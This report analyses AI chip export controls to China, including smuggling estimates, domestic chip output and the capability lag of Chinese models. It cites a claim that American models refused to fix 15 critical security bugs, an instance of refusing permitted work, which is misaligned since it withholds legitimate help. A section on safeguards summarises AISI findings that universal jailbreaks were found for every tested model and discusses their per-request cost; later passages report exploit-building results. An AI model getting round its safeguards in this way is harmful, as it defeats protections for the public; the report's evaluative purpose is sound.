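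Smugglers face the greatest legal risk. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes the Supermicro case, in which three people allegedly diverted servers worth $2.5 billion using false documents and dummy equipment that fooled auditors. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a separate case in August. Buyers in China face less legal risk. Epoch AI notes that selling the chips is not illegal there, although Caijing warns that people who help bring them in can be liable as accomplices to smuggling.

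According to Pan and colleagues, many large Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware because they worry about US sanctions. They can still rent it. Caijing describes a start-up that built a data centre in Guizhou province with about 700 Nvidia servers and leased all of them to one large internet company. The internet company gets the computing power without the chips appearing on its books, but pays the start-up's profit margin on top of the cost of the hardware.

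### What Chinese-made chips cost

People often say that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 5-nanometre-class chips at 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's cost, with about a third of TSMC's yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Both figures are older and less reliable than they sound, though a 2026 Asia Society commentary used them to argue that the controls were working.

The figures go back to a Financial Times report from early 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, three people with ties to Chinese chip designers said that SMIC's prices, not its costs, were 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's for 5-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. In that account the low yield applied only to the 7-nanometre process, but TrendForce, a market research firm, later applied it to both.

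Park Yoo-ak, an analyst at the South Korean brokerage Kiwoom Securities, also made a forecast for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki reports that Park expected a price 50 percent above TSMC's and a yield of about 30 percent, against more than 90 percent at TSMC. By March 2025, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) was relaying a claim that SMIC's costs might be 50 percent higher. Over about a year, a few insiders' statements about prices and one analyst's forecast had become an estimate of production costs.

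SMIC's prices may not reflect its costs. State support could let it sell below cost, and it could also overcharge Huawei, which cannot take its orders to TSMC. The public figures also don't show whether SMIC's price already covers failed chips. If Huawei pays 1.5 times TSMC's price for each wafer and gets 30 working chips where TSMC would deliver 90, each working chip costs 4.5 times as much. But Park gave the low yield as the reason for the higher price, so the price may already cover the failed chips, in which case each working chip costs 1.5 times as much.

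The reason for the extra cost is better established. According to the SemiWiki post, SMIC needs at least four passes to make the finest patterns without EUV machines, while an EUV machine needs one or two. Each additional pass takes machine time and can introduce more defects.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's most advanced process, N+3. The process packs in circuits about as densely as TSMC's N6, but SemiAnalysis also found it less mature and more expensive because of the additional passes. N6 belongs to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation, so a comparison with TSMC's 5-nanometre prices understates SMIC's cost disadvantage. SMIC may also be unable to make many of these chips. Lapedus, in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, describes its 5-nanometre output as small, with poor yields.

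### The effort of getting past safeguards

For hosted models, the closest thing to a price is the time an expert needs to defeat the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023 and summarised the first two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

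This is a large improvement from a very low starting point, but the institute's experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Protection also varied between companies, so an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. These times are for experts; an amateur might need weeks or never succeed, while a state could assign a whole team.

A universal jailbreak also differs from a smuggled chip because the work of finding it is done only once. If a jailbreak took seven hours to find and worked for a thousand requests, the effort would average about 25 seconds per request. If the provider fixed the problem after ten requests, the average would be 42 minutes. The effort per request therefore depends as much on how quickly providers detect and repair failures as on how long the first success takes. None of this effort is necessary if an open-weight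 model can do the task.

### Whom does cost deter?

An actor has reason to go ahead when

V > C + p × L

where V is what the capability is worth to the actor, C is the cost in money and effort, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss if that happens. Controls mainly raise C and p.

Higher prices exclude buyers with small budgets first. A Chinese start-up with 10 million yuan could have bought two B300 servers in late 2025, one in April 2026 and none in October. It could still rent, but it would have trouble reaching the more dependable suppliers, which sell at least 128 servers at a time, according to one trader who spoke to Caijing. Controls also deter people with little at stake. Someone who is merely curious about what a model will say may try for ten minutes but is unlikely to spend a working day on it.

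Wealthier actors are not always harder to deter. A large technology company can easily afford the markup, but it could lose foreign customers, investors and suppliers if the United States sanctions it. An intelligence agency has much less to lose and may value the capability enough to pay almost any price.

Critics can fairly object that the Chinese state could easily afford to pay double. Asia Society, which supports the controls, says China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chip self-sufficiency since 2014. Paying double for all the servers in the Supermicro case would have added $2.5 billion, or about 1 percent of that spending if it totaled $250 billion.

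Supporters can reply that a higher price also means fewer chips. A budget of $1 billion buys about 1,800 B300 servers at the US price, 1,000 at the Chinese price in April and 400 at the price there in October. The state could make up the difference by spending more, but only if smugglers can deliver more servers. If they can't, the extra money pushes up the price.

The 2026 market looks more like the second case. Asking prices more than doubled between April and October, and by December the dealers had run out of stock. High profits attracted newcomers, including restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners, but most of those Caijing met had no servers to sell.

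Asia Society uses the developer Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, as an example of how a shortage of computing power affects a business. After demand overwhelmed its servers, Zhipu limited new daily sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of their earlier number. American companies with far more chips have also had to ration popular products, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

The reply works for a country that wants hundreds of thousands of chips, but not for an agency that needs only a few. Thirty-two B300 servers, the number in the disputed Moonshot contract, would cost about $18 million at the US price and $96 million at December's black-market price. A state that badly wanted those servers would pay the difference if it could find a seller with servers in stock.

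## How much computing power have chip controls kept out?

A developer with one eight-chip server can run a small model and test ideas on it, but training a large model takes far more hardware. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, GPT-4 took about 25,000 AI chips to train, and the largest models may need millions by 2030. Developers with fewer chips can train for longer, but only up to a point. If a training run uses 25,000 chips for three months, a developer with 2,500 of the same chips would need two and a half years, and one with 250 would need 25 years.

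Developers also need chips to run many experiments before they settle on a design, and to serve a released model for as long as people use it. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip can serve 100 people at once. A product with 10 million people online at peak times would then need 100,000 chips. A buyer who got only a few thousand chips past a control couldn't run such a product.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That made it about as powerful in November 2026 as the world's largest data centre was in August 2024, which had 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since then. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger at 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre today.

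### Adding up China's compute

The computing power inside China comes from four sources:

compute in China = legal imports + domestic output + foundry evasion + smuggled chips

Foundry evasion means getting a foreign chip factory (a foundry) to make chips for a restricted company, usually by hiding who the customer is. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad should be counted separately, because the owner can cut off the customer and China could not keep the chips in a crisis.

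ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates each part up to about the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Remote use | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
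| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of the total is inside China. ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need for training and for serving users, also came to about 2.8 million. The ranges are wide, so the close match may be partly luck.

A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese government official said the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If the official meant 16-bit operations, that would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China.

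Legal imports are the best-documented part, since Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. About 86 percent of the legally imported compute arrived after the first controls of October 2022, mostly in chips that Nvidia designed to stay below their thresholds. Chinese buyers got the equivalent of 116,000 H100s from the H800 alone, which BIS did not restrict until October 2023.

The H20, its successor for the Chinese market, is slow at arithmetic, so the roughly 1.5 million that China bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users. Because H100-equivalents count only arithmetic, they understate China's ability to run models.

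The line for Chinese-designed chips already includes those obtained through foundry evasion, so adding a separate figure would count them twice. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the line, and its Ascend 910C chip alone for more than half. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms. A large part of China's "domestic" compute therefore came from foreign factories.

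Remote use is the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure includes nearly all the computing power that American cloud providers own and American AI developers don't rent, so it reflects how much Chinese companies could be using rather than how much they probably use. ChinaTalk suggests that long-distance delays make rented chips abroad unsuitable for large training runs. That seems doubtful, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, wherever the customer is.

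### How Epoch estimates smuggling

Epoch AI's April 2026 study provides the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling to China. Smuggled chips are diverted from the lawful supply chain and then resold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the same total twice, using evidence from each step separately.

Epoch collected indictments and news investigations about chip diversion from 2024 and 2025. The cases range from a college student with six chips to the Supermicro case, with about 80,000. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of the total.

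The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents. The case involves $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. Other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips got there, so Epoch used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. It had imported at least 136,000 of them, but Nvidia's inspection found servers holding only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents. They may be in China or somewhere the inspectors didn't look, and Epoch's range for this figure goes as low as zero. Without Megaspeed, the total for all known cases falls to about 171,000.

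Megaspeed may have both smuggled chips to China and given Chinese companies remote access to the chips it kept. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed bought its servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that smuggling and remote access together probably provide almost half of China's AI compute.

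Epoch then adjusted the known cases for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = (alleged amount × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch used a median of about 25 percent for the share of chip smuggling that is detected. It had no measurement of this share, so it based the figure on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). Epoch expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

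To estimate resale, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for much larger sales between April and July 2025, when the US had blocked the H20 and a single dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It also assumed that dealers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and that users arrange the rest themselves.

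For example, if 75 dealers each sold 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000 between them. Dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 183,000 chips. Epoch ran this calculation many thousands of times with different values. The median for both years together was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two methods gave a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's compute.

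### How much depends on the detection rate

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling comes to light, and the answer matters more than anything else in the diversion estimate. A median of 530,000 with a detection rate of 25 percent implies that Epoch treats roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases as real. Keeping that amount fixed and changing only the detection rate gives these totals:

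| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 50% | 265,000 |
| 80% | 166,000 |

These totals nearly span the range that the diversion method produced, so most of that range's width comes from the assumed detection rate. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for that rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent.

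The lower end of the combined range, 290,000, is also less certain than it looks. It is higher than the lower end of either method's own range. Averaging two estimates narrows the range if their errors are independent, but here the errors overlap. Epoch acknowledges that some of the chips in the Financial Times's reporting on dealers may also be in the Supermicro indictment. A true total of 200,000 would be surprising, but less so than the combined range suggests.

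Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch's. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch's median for that year is 169,000. For 2024 and 2025 together, ChinaTalk's median is 452,000 H100-equivalents, about a third lower than Epoch's. Epoch's figure is higher partly because it counted more chips, 466,000 against 378,000. Epoch also assumed a more powerful mix, in which about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth roughly 2.5 H100s.

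The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of its resale method from CNAS. CNAS (2025) itself had thin evidence. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, and called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

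### What trade records add

Customs records offer a check that does not require guessing how many smugglers get caught. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3 billion or so bought as much compute per dollar as in the Supermicro case, the servers sent through Malaysia alone would come to about 170,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

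Tracing individual shipments has uncovered far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian records.

The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. Newer chips provide more compute per watt, so the total computing power could be higher.

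That is nearly double Epoch's median, but it covers most of another year. Nanos and colleagues also find a mismatch of at least $11 billion in the 2026 trade records. If all of that went on B300 servers at the US price of $550,000 each, it would buy 160,000 chips, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Adding those to Epoch's median gives about 1.1 million, so the two estimates may be consistent. The SemiAnalysis figure and the trade mismatch both need some caution, because SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its figure and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may export.

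### What China can make for itself

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, and because each is much more powerful, they amount to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated a similar share, 4 percent, for 2026 and expected 2 percent in 2027, even with assumptions that favoured Huawei.

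Other Chinese companies add a smaller amount. By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba's chip business had sold about 470,000 chips with the combined computing power of 70,500 H100s, and Cambricon's 170,000 chips were equivalent to 44,000 H100s.

The main constraint on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year use Chinese-made HBM, and half of the total use a slower kind of memory instead.

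If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for serving users than for training, Huawei's output from domestic HBM would be higher, at 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

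These comparisons assume that Chinese memory makers expand roughly as planned, but they could exceed those plans by 2030. In Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, more than half of what Nvidia is selling in 2026. Nvidia will have advanced further by then, but China would no longer be short of compute by today's standards.

### How large is the American lead?

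Published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about 3 to 31, largely because they are based on different ways of counting. Epoch AI estimates, based on where chips are located, that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner, excludes smuggled ones, and puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk includes remote use and puts the Chinese share at about 14 percent.

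*Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It estimates that strictly enforcing controls on smuggling and remote access, and ending H200 licences, would widen the US lead from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent chips from the big American cloud companies, the lead would peak at 7 times in 2027 and shrink to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

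Under strict enforcement, the gap in 2030 could be 5 to 17 times, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. American enforcement strongly affects the gap over the next year or two, but Chinese chip production may matter more by the end of the decade.

### What H200 sales could have done

The ratio of 31 comes from a projection by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and covers only new compute obtained in 2026. IFP estimated how much the United States and China would each obtain that year under different export policies. With no American chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its best chip at the time, the ratio would fall below 4. In the most aggressive export scenario, with every American supplier selling China comparable chips,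 China would obtain slightly more than the United States.

A ratio of 31 to 1 gives China about 3 percent of the computing power the two countries obtain, and a ratio of 4 to 1 gives it 20 percent. The ratio drops so steeply because China starts with very little. For the same reason, it depends heavily on the assumption of no smuggling. If China's own output is Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents and smugglers bring in another 400,000, a ratio of 31 to 1 falls to about 21 to 1, even with no legal Nvidia sales to China.

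The US government allowed sales to China of the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20. IFP calculated that Chinese developers could use such chips to build training systems as capable as American ones at about 50 percent higher cost. It also argued that the sales would add to China's compute rather than replace Chinese chips, because Huawei could not meet domestic demand. That is plausible for 2026, when Huawei is short of memory, but less so as Chinese production grows.

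McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, they would provide more compute than China's own chipmakers could supply until 2028 or 2029. It is unclear whether Nvidia could have made that many without leaving its American customers short. IFP notes that US agencies must refuse exports they believe would take chips from American buyers.

Far fewer chips actually arrived. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese companies had licences but deliveries were still negligible. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips,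 though most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October and had then stopped. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with the report that several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Eighty thousand H200s are less than 3 percent of the quantity in McGuire's scenario and about a tenth of Huawei's output for the year.

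The same article says that a much larger number, about 600,000 H200s, were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That would be nearly as much compute as Epoch's estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. But 600,000 chips would cost about $18 billion, more than seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter, and deliveries had been negligible in July. Either the count is too high or those sales exclude most of the chips.

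The projections described what would happen if Nvidia sold large quantities, so they did not fail. But Washington had already licensed those chips, which makes it hard to credit American controls with keeping them out of China in 2026.

### What would China have bought without controls?

The compute that controls kept out is the difference between what China would have obtained without them and what it did obtain:

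compute kept out = world total × China's share without controls − compute China obtained

The world total by the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents. With Epoch's median for smuggling and ChinaTalk's figures for everything else, China had about 2 million on its own soil and could use another million remotely. The share it would have had without controls is unknown, so the table shows several possibilities, in millions of H100-equivalents:

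| China's share without controls | China's total without controls | Kept out of China | Kept from Chinese users, after remote use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0 | None |
| 15% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The best evidence for a high share comes from the year when Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China between October 2022 and October 2023 exceeded $9 billion. That was about a fifth of the company's revenue. But those sales included gaming chips, and some buyers were probably stocking up before the rules tightened.

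There is also good reason to expect a lower share, because American companies have since greatly increased their spending on AI and Chinese companies have much less to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. State money could have made up part of the difference. A share of 15 to 20 percent seems most likely. At that share, the controls kept 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents out of China by the end of 2025, or between a third and a half of what it would have had. After accounting for remote use, Chinese developers lost between zero and 1 million H100-equivalents.

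Uncertainty about smuggling affects the estimate less than uncertainty about demand. At a share of 20 percent, the controls kept 2.4 million H100-equivalents out of China if smugglers brought in 290,000, and 1 million if they brought in 1.6 million. Moving the share from 10 to 25 percent changes the estimate by 3 million.

H20 sales allow a narrower check that doesn't require guessing China's share. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got the processing power of about 220,000 H100s. The same money would have bought 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each, roughly the price in two of Epoch's smuggling cases. The performance thresholds therefore kept about 500,000 H100-equivalents from these buyers, although the H20's memory made up for some of the loss when they used it to serve models.

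Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If chip controls hold China's purchases steady while the market grows like this, they keep out more computing power each year without being tightened.

In 2026, Chinese companies probably obtained about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware inside China, including licensed H200s and the rough smuggling estimate from trade records. That is 2 percent of Nvidia's output for the year. If they would otherwise have bought 10 percent, the shortfall is 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and at 20 percent it is 4.1 million. The shortfall in Nvidia chips for 2026 alone could therefore rival everything the controls kept out before then. But if the report about Hong Kong is right, about 600,000 of the missing chips were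 approved for sale by the US government, and the Chinese government did not let them in.

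## How far behind have restricted developers been kept?

Fewer chips should mean weaker or later models. The usual way to check is to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, and most estimates from 2026 put the lag between four and ten months, depending on the tests. It is harder to tell how much of that lag comes from chip controls, because Chinese developers also have less money than American ones and started later.

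### Turning test scores into months

Developers report results on different tests, known as benchmarks, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics behind it. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability:

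expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope were 0.2 (an invented figure), a model five points above the difficulty would score 73 percent and a model five points below it would score 27 percent. Epoch fits the values to all the scores at once, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150 points.

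Epoch measures the lag on a given day as the time since an American model first outscored the best Chinese model available that day. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. K2.6 was therefore five months behind on the day of its release. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears.

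The scores are uncertain, so the measured lag depends on how "no better" is defined. K2.6's plausible range runs from 148 to 159, which includes Gemini 3 Pro's score. In its study of open-weight models, Epoch AI counted a newer model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples. By that rule, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Requiring the newer model to have the higher central score raises the average to six months.

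These figures measure the age of the American models that today's best Chinese or open-weight models can match. They don't forecast how long China will take to match today's best American model, and that may well take longer. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. But if recent trends continue, neither Moonshot nor Z.ai will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, until late December, almost nine months later.

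### What the measurements show

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. In Epoch's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had surpassed o3 by late January 2026.

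Open-weight models have been much closer to the frontier than Chinese models. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that they had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. The difference is partly because the best open-weight models were American until about mid-2024. Nearly all leading Chinese models are now open-weight, so the two lags now measure almost the same thing. The estimated open-weight lag rose to four months in May 2026, but this change is too small to establish a trend. In ECI points, the gap went from about 7 to 8, and the uncertainty range for the second figure starts at 7.

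The choice of benchmarks matters more. A developer can train on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident, but the organisers of a private one don't publish its questions. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the private benchmark WeirdML, compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. The team set several score thresholds on each benchmark and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. DeepSeek's R1, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. In 2026 open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. On both, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

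Some of the extra lag on private benchmarks may be measurement error. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised its models' scores. But the WeirdML team suspects the lag on real work is even larger, because developers tend to train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks can score.

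Government testers have reached similar figures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

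The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber skills with short tasks and with simulated attacks on whole networks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the simulated attacks as closed models released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. But GLM-5.2 had not matched Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the research group Lyptus found a similar lag of 5.7 months.

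| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
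| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch also found a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

A single benchmark can give a very different picture from a wider set of tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Epoch's wider set of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 was half a year behind.

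Kimi K3 had a similar reception. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber skills or serious mathematics. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), K3 scored 13 points more than K2.6, which was three months older. From K3's score, scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. Agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is especially good, make up 58 percent of the index.

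### Kimi K3 against the closed models

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested K3's hacking skills on ExploitBench, a benchmark containing 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns partial credit for progress towards one. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month. Both scored well below the leading American models.

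The most severe kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target's machine. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20.

GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps on the 32-step simulated corporate network, compared with 17 for K3 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 came out just a month after GLM-5.2 and closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these step counts are a better guide to relative skill than to success against a real company.

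The testers switched off the American models' usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That is the right comparison for measuring capability lag, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse many of these tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an attacker without special access, the gap between K3 and the best available model may therefore be smaller than the gap in test scores.

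Refusals also affect people doing legitimate security work. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that American models refused to handle.

K3 failed to run its own code on a target, but its successors may succeed. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The tasks differ from those in ExploitBench, so the results are not directly comparable.

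### How much of the lag comes from controls?

Chinese developers would probably have trailed even with unlimited access to chips, so the lag is probably longer than the delay caused by export controls. Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists limited capital alongside export controls as a constraint on Chinese AI companies, particularly start-ups. Pay also differs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for living costs.

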